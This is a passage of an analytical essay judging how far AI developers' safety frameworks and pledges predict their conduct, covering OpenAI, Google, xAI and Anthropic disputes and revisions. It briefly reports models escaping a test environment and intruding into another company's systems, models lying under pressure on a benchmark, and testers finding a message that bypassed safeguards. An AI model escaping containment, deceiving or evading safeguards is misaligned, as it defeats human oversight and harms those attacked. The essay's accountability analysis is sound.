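The four developers that signed the White House pledge rank above the five that did not. Signing may predict good conduct, but it could equally be that large American companies publish more in English about their safety work and score higher on both ratings as a result. The two sets of framework grades overlap more directly, because the index takes its framework indicators from SaferAI and draws on SaferAI's evidence, although its experts do their own scoring. Anthropic's first place in both is therefore closer to one piece of evidence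 than two.

Merely having a framework seems to predict rather little. xAI has published one and still ranks below Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which have not. The index's reviewers gave companies without frameworks some credit for signing safety commitments, though one reviewer dismissed these as "generic and used only as a reference". The institute concluded that reassuring statements from the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI were an unreliable guide to what those companies did.

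The institute chose panellists without conflicts of interest, but one of the seven, Sneha Revanur, founded Encode, an advocacy group whose general counsel is among OpenAI's main critics in the first case below. This connection doesn't make the grades wrong, but it means the panel is not fully independent of OpenAI's critics.

### Three releases that tested written rules

A more direct way to judge a plan is to look at releases where one of its rules seemed to apply. Critics have accused OpenAI, Google and xAI of breaking such rules, and each company has responded.

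OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sorts dangerous capabilities into two levels, High and Critical. If a model reaches High in cybersecurity, the framework requires safeguards against misalignment (the model acting against its developers' intentions) before the company uses it internally on a large scale. The framework's table lists this requirement and the risk behind it in separate columns. The risk is that such a model, "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, could get past the technical controls on its activity. Long-range autonomy means carrying out a long series of actions, such as those needed for a cyberattack, without human direction.

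On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software and the first it treated as High in cybersecurity. In its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that it monitored internal use only after the fact, and that this would not be adequate for the report on internal safeguards that its framework calls for. It said it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was ambiguous. According to OpenAI, the safeguards were meant to apply only to models that also had long-range autonomy, and it had no evidence that this one did.

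The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken its own framework and therefore California's SB 53, which had taken effect the month before. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that the company said it was confident it had complied. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, replied that the wording did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project added that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. The state attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

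The text supports the critics' reading. The list of required safeguards contains no condition about autonomy. Another table in the framework already proposes a misalignment report for models that combine long-range autonomy with High capability in any category, so the special rule for cybersecurity would add little on OpenAI's reading. The critics' reading also predates the dispute. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 revision, had noted that cybersecurity was the only category that triggered such safeguards.

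It makes some sense for OpenAI to waive a safeguard when the reason for it is absent, and the risk column gives autonomy as part of the reason for this rule. The company was also open about its interpretation, which it published on the day of the release. But it admitted that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy and was relying on proxies. The same system card includes findings from American government testers, who saw the model make progress on difficult cyber tasks over tens of hours of analysis. That falls short of running an attack alone, but it is not reassuring.

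OpenAI also treated uncertainty in opposite ways. It classed the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule out that the model was that capable, but when it could not measure autonomy properly, it took the lack of evidence as a reason not to apply the safeguard.

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two newer models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has …* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the models had apparently operated on their own for days. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, asked where the safeguards were now that the argument about autonomy no longer held.

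Critics also said that these models had reached the Critical level, at which the framework requires OpenAI to halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. The wording of this threshold is more open to interpretation. A model can qualify as Critical by finding and exploiting unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended systems, or by devising and carrying out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a broad goal. Johnston conceded that the flaws used against Hugging Face might not have been severe enough to meet the first test, and OpenAI did not tell Nolan whether the models met either one. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gave preliminary evidence that a different model, Astra, might be Critical, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the designation in September. OpenAI therefore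 does sometimes apply its highest threshold to its own models, but only OpenAI decides when a model has reached it.

The evidence on Google and xAI comes from one critic, the Midas Project, whose findings Gallagher describes in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. In its framework, Google promises new evaluations whenever an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026 it updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode of its Gemini 3 model. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, while Gemini 3 Pro scored 31.1%.

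When the Midas Project asked about new risk evaluations, a Google spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the evaluations of that model applied. The company later added that its further safety evaluations had confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety document. The Midas Project inferred that Deep Think had been running on this new model all along, and that the public had therefore been using an unannounced frontier model for seven days.

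That inference is plausible but unproven. Even if it is wrong, Google's first answer is weak, because the rule as Gallagher quotes it depends on how much better the update performs, regardless of the underlying model. A score that more than doubles looks like a material increase. The second answer is better, since the quoted rule requires evaluations but does not mention publishing them. Google may have kept its promise if it ran the evaluations before the launch, but outsiders have only Google's word that it ran them then.

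xAI had promised at Seoul to publish a framework by February 2025. What it published that month was a draft consisting largely of placeholders, and the fuller version arrived in August, six months late. The new framework did contain an unusually clear limit. xAI would not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a benchmark that tests whether models say things they don't believe when put under pressure. One week later the company released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%.

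xAI's defence was that the model was for coding, so the limit did not apply. The Midas Project answered that losing control of a model is, if anything, a bigger danger when the model takes actions on a computer than when it only chats. The critics have the better of this, since a coding agent that misreports what it has done could cause real trouble. Still, the "may utilize" wording that METR recorded gives xAI a technical way out.

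The company later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which scored 49%. Gallagher calls this an honesty rate, but it must be a dishonesty rate, since she also says it was just below the limit.

None of the three companies admitted to breaking a rule, and each argued that the rule did not cover its release. Predicting whether a company will comply therefore requires examining how easily it can decide that its rules don't apply. Even a strict threshold may have no effect if the company also chooses which models it covers.

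These cases can't show how often companies break their rules, because watchdogs write about the releases that look suspicious. OpenAI's system card also records that the company kept applying its High safeguards for biology to GPT-5.3-Codex, as it had for other models in the series, but nobody wrote an article about that.

### What happened to pledges in older industries

Companies in other industries have signed voluntary pledges for decades, and researchers have compared them with companies that didn't sign. The best-known case is Responsible Care, which the American chemical industry's trade association set up after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. Members promised to follow codes of good practice on health, safety and the environment, but the association had no explicit penalties for those that fell short. King and Lenox (2000), in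 *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared the pollution of members and non-members. They found that members improved more slowly, with no sign that the programme had sped them up. Members also tended to pollute more than other companies in their sectors.

If dirtier companies are more likely to join, membership is evidence against a company, with a likelihood ratio below 1 in the terms of the previous section. The likely reason is that a pledge is most useful to a company with a bad reputation to repair, provided nobody checks whether it follows through.

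The Responsible Care result fits a wider pattern. *Assessing the Performance of Voluntary Environmental Programs* (Darnall and Sides, 2008), a meta-analysis, found that participants in such programmes overall did not improve their environmental performance more than other firms did. Results were especially poor when participants monitored themselves. AI developers also largely monitor themselves, since they write their own frameworks, run most of the tests and decide whether they have passed.

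When a company joins can also be informative. In *Voluntary Agreements to Improve Environmental Quality*, Delmas and Montes-Sancho (2010) studied Climate Challenge, an agreement between the US Department of Energy and electricity companies to cut greenhouse gases. The companies that joined at the start made more substantive efforts than those that joined later, whose participation was largely symbolic. Early joiners had also faced more political pressure from their states. A late joiner can share the credit earlier members have built up while doing little itself. The White House scores fit this pattern, though Inflection's case is a reason for caution.

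A broad statement of values predicts even less. In August 2019, 181 chief executives signed the Business Roundtable's statement that a corporation should serve its workers, customers and communities as well as its shareholders. *Do Socially Responsible Firms Walk the Talk?* (Raghunandan and Rajgopal, 2024) found that the signatories had broken environmental and labour laws more often than other firms in their industries. Large, famous companies may attract more inspectors, which could explain part of the difference, but signing was still not a sign of better conduct.

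AI companies differ from chemical firms in ways that could help them keep their pledges. There are few of them, they are constantly in the news, and many of their employees care about safety and can easily find work elsewhere. But pledges were easier to check in the older studies, because researchers could compare them with pollution figures that companies had to report by law, or with government records of violations. Nobody has comparable data for AI, so Wang and colleagues had to compare companies' promises with the companies' own accounts of how they had kept them.

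### What makes a plan worth reading

xAI's limit was the easiest rule to check in the three disputes. A score of 71.9% is clearly over a limit of 50%, whereas people who read safety frameworks professionally still disagree about what OpenAI's Critical threshold means. But a numerical limit also gives a company an exact target, so a score of 49% would raise doubts about whether the model had become more honest or only better at the test.

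Strict thresholds also put pressure on whoever does the measuring. Holden Karnofsky helped design Anthropic's framework, which has since lost its binding commitment to pause. According to Gallagher, Karnofsky said the old version had created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the relevant capabilities. Karnofsky did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable calls as a result. But a company under that kind of pressure shouldn't be the only one testing its models, so a numerical limit is worth most when somebody else runs the test.

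Dates are also easy to check, and xAI's missed deadline was evidence that the company did not take its promise very seriously. Meeting a deadline is weaker evidence of commitment, since most deadlines so far have been for publishing documents. It would be stronger evidence if the deadline were for something expensive, such as a finished security upgrade or the first report from an outside auditor.

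A plan should also specify who makes the final decision. OpenAI's framework is fairly clear about this. A Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leaders can accept or reject them, and a committee of the board oversees the result. Outsiders therefore know who is responsible, although the Future of Life Institute wants OpenAI to remove the leaders' power to overrule the group. The institute could not determine which body at Google DeepMind, if any, could stop a release against the wishes of senior executives. Naming a decision-maker is weaker evidence than setting a numerical limit, because the person named may have no real power. It becomes more useful as outsiders learn whether that person ever says no.

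Outside checks are probably the most valuable feature, as the poor record of self-monitored environmental programmes suggests. They can work in AI. Before the release of GPT-5.3-Codex, the UK's AI Security Institute spent about ten hours attacking its safeguards and found a single message that could often get past them. OpenAI published the result. But the testers examined the model, and nobody outside OpenAI had the job of deciding whether the company had followed its framework. The Future of Life Institute found that almost no developer gets a truly independent review of its safety evaluations, and that OpenAI's outside testing finished only after a period of broad internal use.

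An outside audit is weak evidence when the plan is vague. If a company promises only to take appropriate measures, the auditor will find that it did. A plan with both specific wording and outside checks is much better evidence than a plan with only one of them.

### When the law requires everyone to publish

In the previous section's invented example, 90% of reliable companies and 60% of unreliable ones published a plan, so seeing a plan raised the probability that a company was reliable from 50% to 60%. Once the law requires a plan and every company obeys, both figures are 100%, their ratio is 1, and seeing a plan leaves the probability at 50%. Outsiders also lose the more useful evidence, a missing plan, because careless companies that would once have published nothing now publish one too.

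The law may also make the documents less informative, because it rewards loose wording. California can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues point out that it remains legally unclear what counts as a violation. Anthropic wrote a separate, thinner document to satisfy the California law. OpenAI also has a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which says that its risk assessment process "may take place" throughout a model's lifecycle. This could mean that assessments can happen at any stage, but the wording would still make a violation hard to prove.

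A legal duty could make companies more likely to keep their promises, even though it makes the reliable companies harder to identify. Critics of GPT-5.3-Codex could accuse OpenAI of breaking the law only because SB 53 existed. A year earlier, they could only have accused it of breaking a voluntary promise. The maximum fine is trivial for a company that Gallagher says is worth $730 billion, but an official finding that it had violated its own safety plan would hurt it in other ways.

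Promises that go beyond the legal minimum can still distinguish one company from another. When frameworks were voluntary, a developer that set a numerical limit and broke it risked only some embarrassment. A developer that breaks the same limit in a legally binding framework risks a fine and a public finding against it, so the promise is now better evidence that the company expects to keep it.

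## Safety promises that were revised or withdrawn

Companies often drop a promise before anyone can catch them breaking it. The best figures come from climate targets, which specify amounts and dates. *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (Jiang, Kim and Lu) traced 1,041 firms that had promised to cut their greenhouse gas emissions by 2020. Of these, 633 met their targets and 88 failed. The other 320, nearly a third, had not reported the outcome by 2021, so their targets were classed as "disappeared".

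Not all of the 320 firms were hiding something, since some had replaced the old target with a more ambitious one for a later year. As a group, the 320 had cut emissions about as much as the firms that succeeded, but they had been more likely to fall behind schedule in earlier years. Jiang and colleagues could calculate the result for firms whose target was for total emissions, using figures the firms had disclosed, and found that 63% would have missed. If the same share applied to all 320, about 290 of the 1,041 firms fell short, more than three times the 88 on record. The pandemic explains few of the disappearances, since only 15% happened in 2020.

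Jiang and colleagues found no link between how ambitious a target was and whether the company missed it, so their results don't support the excuse that a company fell short because it aimed high.

The press covered only three of the 88 firms that missed their targets, and all three had admitted it in their sustainability reports. Most of the others had not disclosed it. Missing a target had no significant effect on share prices, environmental ratings or the tone of press coverage, although announcing the targets years earlier had improved both ratings and coverage. Shares in two of the three firms in the news, Kraft Heinz and FedEx, fell by 4% to 6% relative to expectations around the time of the articles, and both firms faced environmental proposals from shareholders the next year. Two cases are weak evidence, but they suggest a bad incentive, in which a firm gets credit for making a promise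 and is penalized only if it admits breaking it.

The early lag may be the most useful of these findings for someone watching AI developers. A company can fall behind on a promise long before dropping it, so progress is worth checking well ahead of the deadline. Anthropic's promise to pause is the best-documented AI case.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first safety framework from any developer, in September 2023. The policy sorted safeguards into increasingly strict AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Anthropic said it would pause if a model was about to reach a capability that required the next level and the safeguards weren't ready. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), the second version, described this as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Anthropic's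 *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) kept the sentence.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) had an escape clause in a footnote from the start. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research centre GovAI, compares the clause's wording across versions. In 2023, Anthropic said that it might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor being about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help prevent. From October 2024, the clause said that Anthropic might loosen them if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then also press the US government to regulate.

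The 2024 clause was far broader than the 2023 clause because it applied to an ordinary competitor with weaker safeguards, not only to a bad actor. Yet the summary at the front of the policy still presented the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy.

Anthropic also loosened some smaller rules around the time they became inconvenient. Its history of the policy (Anthropic, 2026) records that in 2024 the company finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. The company then extended the interval to six months because, it said, frequent deadlines led to rushed testing. The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) shows two more cases from 2025. In March the company dropped a promise to define the tests for the next safety level by the time it developed models at the current one. On 14 May it decided that its ASL-3 security standard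 need not protect against sophisticated insiders. Before then, the standard had excluded only those working for states. Eight days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model it placed under ASL-3.

Each of these changes has a defence. Few companies would have reported a three-day delay. Anthropic defended the change on insiders by arguing that the main danger at that level came from large numbers of users getting round the safeguards, and that the few employees able to steal a model made little difference. But the March change looks a lot like the early lag in the emissions study. Anthropic was about to need ASL-3 and still had not worked out what ASL-4 would involve, and a promise to pause until certain safeguards are ready means little if those safeguards have not been specified.

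### What version 3.0 removed and added

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0 and dropped the commitment to pause. It also stopped specifying safeguards two capability levels ahead. Anthropic recommended that the whole industry adopt security strong enough to keep states from stealing model weights, but did not promise to do so alone. Under the old policy, once a model could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, the company had to explain in writing how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. Version 3.0 dropped this requirement. According to Williams and Freund, it also stopped covering radiological and nuclear weapons and removed its references to cyber operations, without explanation.

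In exchange, Anthropic promised to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its public models and the riskiest of its internal ones and explaining why it went ahead with them. It also promised to maintain its ASL-3 protections whatever its competitors did, and to publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals that it describes as public targets rather than hard commitments. If the company justifies a decision partly by the risks that other developers already create, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of the directors, must both approve the report.

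A conditional version of the pause remains in an appendix, for models that could automate or dramatically accelerate AI research. Anthropic will delay such a model until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will also delay if every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards and Anthropic's are worse. The first condition may never hold for long. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has written that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

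Anthropic (2026) explained the change mainly by what had gone wrong since 2023. Its tests often couldn't settle whether a model had passed a threshold. In biology, its models passed most of the quick tests, but longer laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were released before the results came in. Governments had moved more slowly than the company had hoped. Some higher-level safeguards might also be impossible for one company to build, because the research organisation RAND had found that the strongest grade of security was "currently not possible". Anthropic said it could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but that this would have defeated their purpose.

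Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, also stressed how much work even the ASL-3 protections had taken. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time magazine that Anthropic would help nobody if it stopped training models while its competitors raced ahead.

The trouble with testing and the cost of the safeguards are better reasons than competition, because Anthropic discovered them after making the promise. It already had strong rivals when it made the promise in 2023, but it expected governments and other developers to join in by the time the promise became expensive to keep, and they did not.

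### Whether the promise was binding

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, and the writer Zvi Mowshowitz objected that Anthropic's staff had described the policy to outsiders as binding. The company could answer that the policy had always included the escape clause. Williams and Freund accept that the clause made every commitment conditional in principle, but say Anthropic gave the impression that the pause was binding and failed to correct it.

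The critics have the stronger argument. An employee or legislator who read only the first sentence of the policy would have believed something that the footnote contradicted, and Anthropic should have prevented that. But the footnote was public, and anyone judging a developer's promise should read the exceptions before the summary.

A similar argument had broken out in March 2024, when Anthropic released Claude 3 and presented its largest model as the best available. Several people outside the company had understood from private conversations that it would not advance the frontier of AI capabilities. In 2023 Anthropic had written that it did not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities and that it had held back its first Claude model in 2022. But nobody produced a published promise never to take the lead, so outsiders had no text to hold executives to if they had made one privately.

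Amodei has since defended being ahead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argues that a leading company has more power to pull others towards good practice, though he concedes that being ahead also accelerates the field. Whatever he told people earlier, it is no longer reasonable to expect Anthropic to stay behind.

### A mixed verdict from GovAI

Williams and Freund disliked version 3.0 at first but came to like it more after reading it closely. They thought Anthropic had three options. It could keep the promise and pause, which it believed would leave it unable to do safety research. It could keep the promise and use the escape clause when the time came, which would tempt it to argue that its models added little risk. Or it could openly drop the promise and replace it with other measures, which they thought was the best option. They also pointed out that Anthropic hadn't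 lowered any safeguard already in use.

Their worries were serious, though. A company that breaks a promise to pause faces a scandal, but one that publishes a report admitting to high risk and carries on will probably face much less outcry. Other developers had modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's and might now copy the retreat without copying the new reports. Anthropic would still set its own goals and judge its own progress. It could easily have made other firm promises, such as a minimum level of staffing for its safety goals or a board vote before it releases the most capable models.

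They were not more alarmed partly because they had never thought Anthropic likely to pause. If many informed people thought the same, the promise was already a weak signal, and withdrawing it mostly made public what those people had assumed.

But the list of options leaves out a pause of limited length. Anthropic could have promised to pause for, say, two months whenever a model crossed a threshold before the safeguards were ready. That would burden the company far less than stopping until they were ready, and outsiders could check the dates to see whether it had kept the promise.

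### What has happened since version 3.0

Anthropic updated the policy four more times between April and July 2026, partly to strengthen it. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can now demand an outside review of a Risk Report and must approve the choice of reviewers. Anthropic must also disclose where it has removed material from the public version. But it loosened the policy on sharing the complete report internally. The company used to share it with all staff who had regular clearance, but since July it has only promised to share it with at least 200 employees.

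The July update also changed the threshold for automated research, which Anthropic reaches if AI doubles the pace of AI progress. Suppose progress would have slowed to half its usual rate without AI tools, and the tools bring it back to normal. Anthropic now says this would not meet the threshold, because the threshold is meant to detect runaway acceleration.

The timing of that change was awkward. METR reviewed the relevant part of Anthropic's August Risk Report with access to the complete text. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), METR calculated that the private figures implied progress at 1.97 times the baseline rate, and thought Anthropic might plausibly have crossed the threshold by 15 July, a week after the update took effect. Most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking it hadn't. Still, a developer that redefines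 a limit when it is so close to reaching it can't expect outsiders to accept its reason entirely on trust.

On 10 November Anthropic announced in a stock market filing that it had met the threshold. It based this judgment on its overall rate of progress and what it expected of future models. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. According to Williams and Freund, the threshold in version 3.0 was the old policy's definition of its highest level of research ability. So Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause less than nine months before saying that it had reached a similar danger level. The old rules might still not have required a pause, because they concerned what a particular model could do, and Anthropic does not think its newest released model has reached that level.

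Then, on 30 November, Amodei revealed that Anthropic had paused anyway. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that the company had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure its model weights and improve alignment. Anthropic also planned to wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research into more capable ones. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that the company had also stopped the general release of new advanced models.

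No promise obliged Anthropic to pause, so the pause is better evidence of what the company wants than a required one would be. Because the pause is voluntary, Anthropic also decides how long it lasts. Under the old policy, the delay would have continued until the safeguards were ready.

In the same essay, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, answered that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when that requires a sacrifice, sometimes doesn't, and at other times has little choice.

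The company has so far kept most of what it promised in place of the pause. It published Risk Reports in February and August, and the August *Risk Report* (Anthropic, 2026) includes a section on how the policy had changed since the previous report. It reported two completed Roadmap goals in April. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that in October, nearly three months early, the company finished another goal, an automated system for finding ways round its biological weapons safeguards. The system was meant to do at least as well as all the participants in the company's bug bounty combined, and Anthropic did the comparison itself. These are promises to write documents and do research, so by the logic of Sobel's model they are weak evidence about a promise that would require the company to give up its lead.

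### Withdrawn promises at other developers

When OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it dropped its rule against releasing models that scored above "medium". It can now release a model with High capability if it judges the safeguards sufficient. The practical difference may be small, because the old score already took safeguards into account. OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion as a catastrophic risk and now covers it under its ordinary usage rules.

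The more important change was a clause that lets OpenAI relax its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must confirm that the risks have changed, say publicly that it is relaxing its requirements, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Anthropic had adopted a similar clause six months earlier, but OpenAI attached conditions to its version and put it in the main text, where readers were less likely to miss it.

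In July 2023, OpenAI announced a team to work out how to control AI systems smarter than people, and said it would dedicate 20% of the computing power it had secured so far to this work over four years. It disbanded the team in May 2024, after both of the team's leaders had resigned. One of them, Jan Leike, said the team had struggled to get computing power, and Fortune reported that OpenAI had never provided the promised share. OpenAI never published how much it had allocated. Although the promise was arguably not yet due, since it ran for four years, this is one of the industry's clearest examples of a safety target that disappeared.

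In 2018, after employees protested against a military contract, Google pledged not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated international norms. It publicly withdrew both pledges in February 2025, saying that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments should work together on national security. It replaced the list of forbidden uses with a promise of appropriate human oversight and respect for international law. A promise of appropriate oversight is harder to check than a ban on weapons. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had also moved away from earlier bans on military use, though Anthropic later refused some of the Pentagon's terms.

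Google DeepMind had never firmly promised to pause, so it had less to withdraw than Anthropic did. In an early 2025 revision, it added that its adoption of the safeguards might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Meta said in 2025 that it would stop developing a model that reached its critical level of risk.

By July 2026, according to the institute's index, all four companies had weakened or dropped their pledges to pause on their own. In its recommendations, the institute asked only Anthropic and Google DeepMind to reverse course on pausing, which suggests it considered their retreats the clearest.

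All four companies had scored above average on the White House commitments, so a good score did not predict that a company would stand by a promise to pause. This does not show that high scorers are more likely to weaken their pledges, because a company can only weaken a pledge it has made.

Still, all four developers weakened their promises to pause unilaterally, which is a bad base rate. The sample is small, and the cases are not independent, because each developer could cite the others as justification and all faced competitive pressure at the same time. But anyone who hears a fifth developer make such a promise should start by assuming that it will weaken the promise before the pause is due.

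Around the same time, the heads of these companies began to speak more favorably about pausing together. According to the index, Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed having the option to slow or pause, and the chief executive of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause. Each wanted other companies, including Chinese ones, to stop at the same time under terms everyone could verify, and none offered to pause first. These statements may well be sincere, but a promise with so many conditions is very hard to break.

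### How to read a revision

The word "revision" covers everything from fixing a definition to abandoning a principle. A few questions help to separate them.

A company that weakens a safety promise should be judged partly on how much warning it gave. Anthropic's rules allow it to publish a new version of its policy on the day the version takes effect, as it did with version 3.0. California's law is looser still, since a developer has 30 days to publish a material change after making it. Neither gives anyone time to object before the change takes effect. A company could promise that any weakening will take effect only after three months, and that the old rule will bind it until then. This would constrain the company little unless it wanted to use a revision to release a particular model, which is the case outsiders worry about. Giving no notice, as OpenAI did with its promise of computing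 power, should count heavily against a company.

How soon a revision comes before the next release or threshold is also revealing. Anthropic narrowed its security standard eight days before it released the first model that had to meet it. The timing of version 3.0 is a problem too. On 10 February 2026, the company said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the level of an entry-level researcher, but that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later, Anthropic removed that threshold in version 3.0.

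The timing can have an innocent explanation, because companies learn what is wrong with a rule when they first have to apply it. The date alone therefore doesn't show whether the reason for a revision was good or bad. Anthropic also published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, which covered some of the same ground as the missing requirement. The timing matters most when the revision removes a burden the company would otherwise have faced within weeks.

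The reasons a company gives for dropping a promise deserve more attention than they usually get, because some of them would also justify dropping other promises. If a company drops a test because it has found that the test doesn't work, that reason applies only to that test. But if it drops a promise because its rivals have made no such promise, it could use the same reason to drop nearly any promise that costs money. So when Anthropic says that it must not fall behind, outsiders should ask which of its remaining commitments it could drop for the same reason. It would probably keep publishing its Risk Reports, which cost little, but it might drop an expensive safeguard.

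A sincere reason should also affect what the company does next. Williams and Freund argue that a company that believes no developer can realistically act alone should push hard for rules that bind everyone, and in early 2026 they thought Anthropic was doing less than its own argument required. Amodei has since proposed legislation that would include limits on the pace of development. *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that the company also plans a policy framework on the subject by mid-January 2027, so outsiders will soon have another dated promise to check.

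A replacement promise can make up for part of the loss, but only if the public could see the company fail to keep it. Anthropic's Risk Reports meet this test because anyone can check whether one has been published, and METR could dispute the claims in one of them. The Roadmap is weaker because Anthropic can miss a goal without breaking a promise, though it has said that falling short would reflect poorly on it. Google's new language on weapons is weaker still, and OpenAI offered nothing specific to replace its 20% pledge.

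The final question is whether a revision weakened any safeguard already in use. Under Version 3.0, people using Claude on 25 February 2026 had the same protections as the day before, and the company had lowered only its promises about future models. That difference matters, but it can make a company look better than it should. If-then commitments are meant to govern models that do not exist yet, so a developer could weaken every one of them and still truthfully say that current protections had not changed.

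### Whether an honest withdrawal should cost trust

If a company publicly withdrew a promise before it fell due and explained why, some people would think better of the company, and others would stop believing anything it said.

One reason to judge the change more harshly is that the company may have already benefited from the promise. Amodei says that Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, and that many joined because of some responsible practice it was known for. If the commitment to pause was one of those practices, the company benefited from it for more than two years and gave it up before keeping it required any sacrifice. The firms in the emissions study similarly got better ratings when they announced their targets and lost nothing when they missed them. If a company may withdraw a promise whenever it becomes burdensome, the promise is only a prediction of what the company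 will do, and people who changed jobs or softened legislation because of it have been let down even if nobody lied.

Still, openly withdrawing a promise is better than the alternatives. A company that has decided not to pause can leave the promise on its website and later argue that the rule doesn't apply, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.3-Codex, or it can say nothing, as with the 20% pledge. An open withdrawal at least gives regulators time to write a law and employees time to leave. It also makes the company's other statements a little more believable, because the company has shown that it will publish bad news about itself.

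Both sides are right, because they are predicting different things. In an invented example, an outsider thinks a developer is equally likely to pause or not to pause when its promise requires it. Of the developers that would pause, 5% announce that they are withdrawing the promise anyway, perhaps on legal advice. Of those that would not, 40% do. An announcement then lowers the probability that the developer would pause from 50% to 11%. If half of the developers that would not pause are candid, and 60% of the candid ones announce a withdrawal compared with 20% of the others, an announcement raises the probability that a developer in this group is candid from 50% to 75%. The outsider should then expect less restraint from a developer that announces a withdrawal, but trust its reports more.

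These numbers also imply that a developer that leaves its promise in place deserves only a little more confidence. The probability that it would pause rises from 50% to only 61%, because many companies that would never pause have not said so yet.

By this reasoning, Anthropic's withdrawal should have lowered everyone's estimate of the chance that it would stop until its safeguards were ready, and its six-week delay should have raised that estimate only slightly. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) also takes a mixed view of the company, writing that it has done some admirable things at substantial sacrifice and other things that are deeply disappointing.

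Critics have some influence over whether developers withdraw promises openly or quietly. If they treat an announced withdrawal as harshly as a hidden one, the next developer that wants to abandon a promise will have a strong reason to do it quietly, as many of the 320 firms probably did. Critics should penalize hidden withdrawals considerably more than public ones, while still penalizing both.

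## Past restraint: models held back and contracts refused

A developer shows restraint when it gives up something, such as a product launch or a contract, because it thinks going ahead would be unsafe. Anthropic's six-week training delay is one example, but it is too recent for anyone to know what the company will do next. Older cases are more useful because outsiders can check how long the restraint lasted and whether the company repeated it.

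Companies also hold models back for reasons other than safety. The announcement may be good marketing, the model may not work well, the lawyers may be nervous, or the company may not have enough chips to meet demand. These reasons lead to different predictions about what the company will do next. For example, a company that was waiting for chips will release its next model as soon as it has them.

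### Two early delays

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote passable English prose, and withheld the full version because people might use it for fake news, spam and impersonation. It released a small version immediately, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

OpenAI gave up little by delaying the release. It was still a nonprofit when it announced GPT-2 and had no product built on the model. The delay annoyed researchers who could not check OpenAI's results, but it also produced headlines around the world about an AI too dangerous to release, so the marketing explanation fits quite well. In OpenAI's favour, it had written in its 2018 charter that it expected safety concerns to reduce what it published, so it had given its reason before it had this model to withhold. In August two researchers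 from Brown University released their own version of the full model, and after that the delay had little practical effect.

OpenAI offered its next model, GPT-3, only through a paid service, and again gave safety as one of its reasons. By then, keeping a model's weights private also made money. Someone who had predicted from GPT-2 that OpenAI would keep its best models' weights private would have been right. But holding back GPT-2 was no evidence that OpenAI would give up revenue, because it had given up almost none.

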